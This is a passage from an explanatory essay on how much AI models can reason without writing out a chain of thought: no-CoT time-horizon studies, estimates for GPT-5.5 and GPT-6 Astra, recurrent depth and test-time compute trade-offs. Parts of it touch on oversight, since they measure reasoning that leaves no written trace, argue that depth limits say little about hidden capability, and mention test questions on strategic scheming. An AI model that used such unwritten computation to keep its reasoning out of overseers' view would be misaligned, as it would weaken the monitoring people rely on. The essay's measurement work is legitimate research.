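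The teacher in this experiment wrote its quick answers without reasoning first, so students trained on the conclusions of its reasoning might have done better. Boizard and colleagues also trained students on quick answers and reasoning traces shuffled together. When a quarter to a half of the examples contained reasoning, students improved substantially at mathematics and still wrote short responses. Some of the benefit of the traces therefore carried over to answers with little written reasoning.

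### Three minutes without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., June 2026) measured what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT). Extending earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, it tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

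The measure of difficulty was the time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil. Ward and colleagues had recorded times for some questions and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve of the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time and b determines how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At t = h the model is right half the time, so h is called its 50 per cent time horizon.

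For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. If both trends held for three years, the horizon without reasoning would grow about 8-fold and the horizon with reasoning about 65-fold. The trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they think has produced most of the progress since then. The tasks also differ, since an agent working on software can run its program and see what goes wrong.

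A model might also answer quickly because it remembers a fact that a person would have to work out or look up. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. They also included many that depend on reasoning, and consider the overall figure a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. When they analysed each subject separately, the doubling time stayed between 246 and 387 days. Remembering an answer replaces thinking only for queries like those in training, as with the practised sums in alphabet arithmetic.

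Human minutes are also a poor guide to the number of serial steps, because a network may have a computational shortcut that people lack. Ward and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in any successful attempt out of eight. GPT-5.5 reached 50 per cent accuracy on questions that needed about 1,500 tokens by this measure, and the doubling time for this length was 437 days. The measure leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved, and it still counts tokens that repeat or check earlier steps.

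Ward and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what models can work out without writing out their reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so forcing them to do so may lower their scores.

### A model that outgrew the test

*Think Fast*, the paper behind these results, predicted a median horizon of seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from later in 2026, applied most of the same tests to a newer OpenAI model. These are some of the percentages of questions answered correctly without written reasoning.

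| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The gains are clear, but they are hard to express as a horizon, the length of question at which the success rate falls to one half. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten sets of questions, and the suite had too few long questions to locate that point. The fitted curve put the horizon at questions that take people 2.5 hours, but it was so flat that it also implied about 37 per cent success on 16-hour questions.

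The analysts therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get them all wrong. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave nine minutes. They considered 15 to 40 minutes most likely. According to the post's opening summary, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

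A commenter objected that the upper limit of one hour depends on the invented zeros. Astra might well solve some real two-hour questions, in which case the data would support only a horizon above eight minutes. This objection seems right, and the older figure, for GPT-5.5, is also uncertain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The question length at which Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time is less sensitive to the invented questions, and came out between one and two minutes with or without them.

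Averaging also hides large differences between tasks. Among the tests that gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging an AI agent's behaviour from its actions. Solving a KenKen usually means trying numbers and going back when they don't fit, which may be hard to do in one pass.

Part of the improvement may come from the network's design. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a network passes its internal numbers through the same layers more than once. Raschka considers these reports likely but unconfirmed, and explains the technique with a smaller model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 blocks of layers twice to get 44 steps from the weights for 22. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within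 a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a separate test in which Astra's horizon was about seven times GPT-4's, and argues that depth is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Looping is a form of test-time compute that leaves no written trace, and training can partly replace it too. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compares a looped model of 0.8 billion parameters with a twin without a loop. After 5 billion tokens of further training, the twin needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped model. The loop increased training compute by a similar amount, 16 to 25 per cent depending on how one counts. Training longer without the loop was therefore about as good a use of training compute, and it avoided the extra compute that the loop uses for every answer. Early in training the twin needed only 0.90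 times as many tokens, so the loop became harder to replace as training went on.

None of these horizons isolates the effect of training on slow answers. A model like GPT-5.5 has learned from human writing, worked solutions and its own successful attempts, and its score without reasoning reflects all of this training. Isolating the effect would require training two copies of one model, one on slow answers and the other on quick answers to the same questions, then testing both without written reasoning. Yu and colleagues made nearly this comparison on joining letters and tracking coin flips, but the horizon studies include no similar comparison for general questions.

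### Where test-time compute belongs

Suppose the two laboratories with identical files also train identical networks. One uses a single pass for each answer, while the other uses the network to guide a long search. The second will usually get better answers. Both networks trained on the same labels, so the difference comes from how much compute each laboratory uses at test time.

An experiment in the Astra post comes close to this case. The analysts added a list of numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on up to 500) to the end of each question. The numbers contained no information about the problem and the weights stayed the same, but accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points from 77 per cent. The extra tokens presumably gave the network more positions at which to compute, as the spaces between digits may have done in multiplication. However, on one set of numerical questions about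 strategic scheming, adding ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Training still affects how much a system gains from longer thinking. In the work of Li, Emad and colleagues, an instruction to think carefully helped the student model trained on traces but not the one trained on answers. How much thinking a developer expects a model to do can also change how it should be trained. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied models that make several attempts at a question and succeed if any attempt is right. A network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so k attempts take k times as much computation, and a network half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same computation. If the larger network succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts and the smaller one on 20 per cent, two attempts by the smaller one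 succeed 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time.

Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters. For a fixed budget per answer, the best choice was a much smaller network trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Their result, like the eight-attempt score of Hu and colleagues, assumes that somebody can recognize the right attempt.

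GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes computing that serves a user's request from computing that produces training data. If a model reasons for an hour about a query, its developer can send the answer to the user, add it to a training set, or do both. The answer is a slow answer, in the sense of a label, only if the developer adds it to a training set.

Models that were not trained on the answers of a slow procedure can also use extra computing at answer time. For example, a hospital with no slow procedure to fall back on could run its survival network on several versions of a scan and average the predictions.
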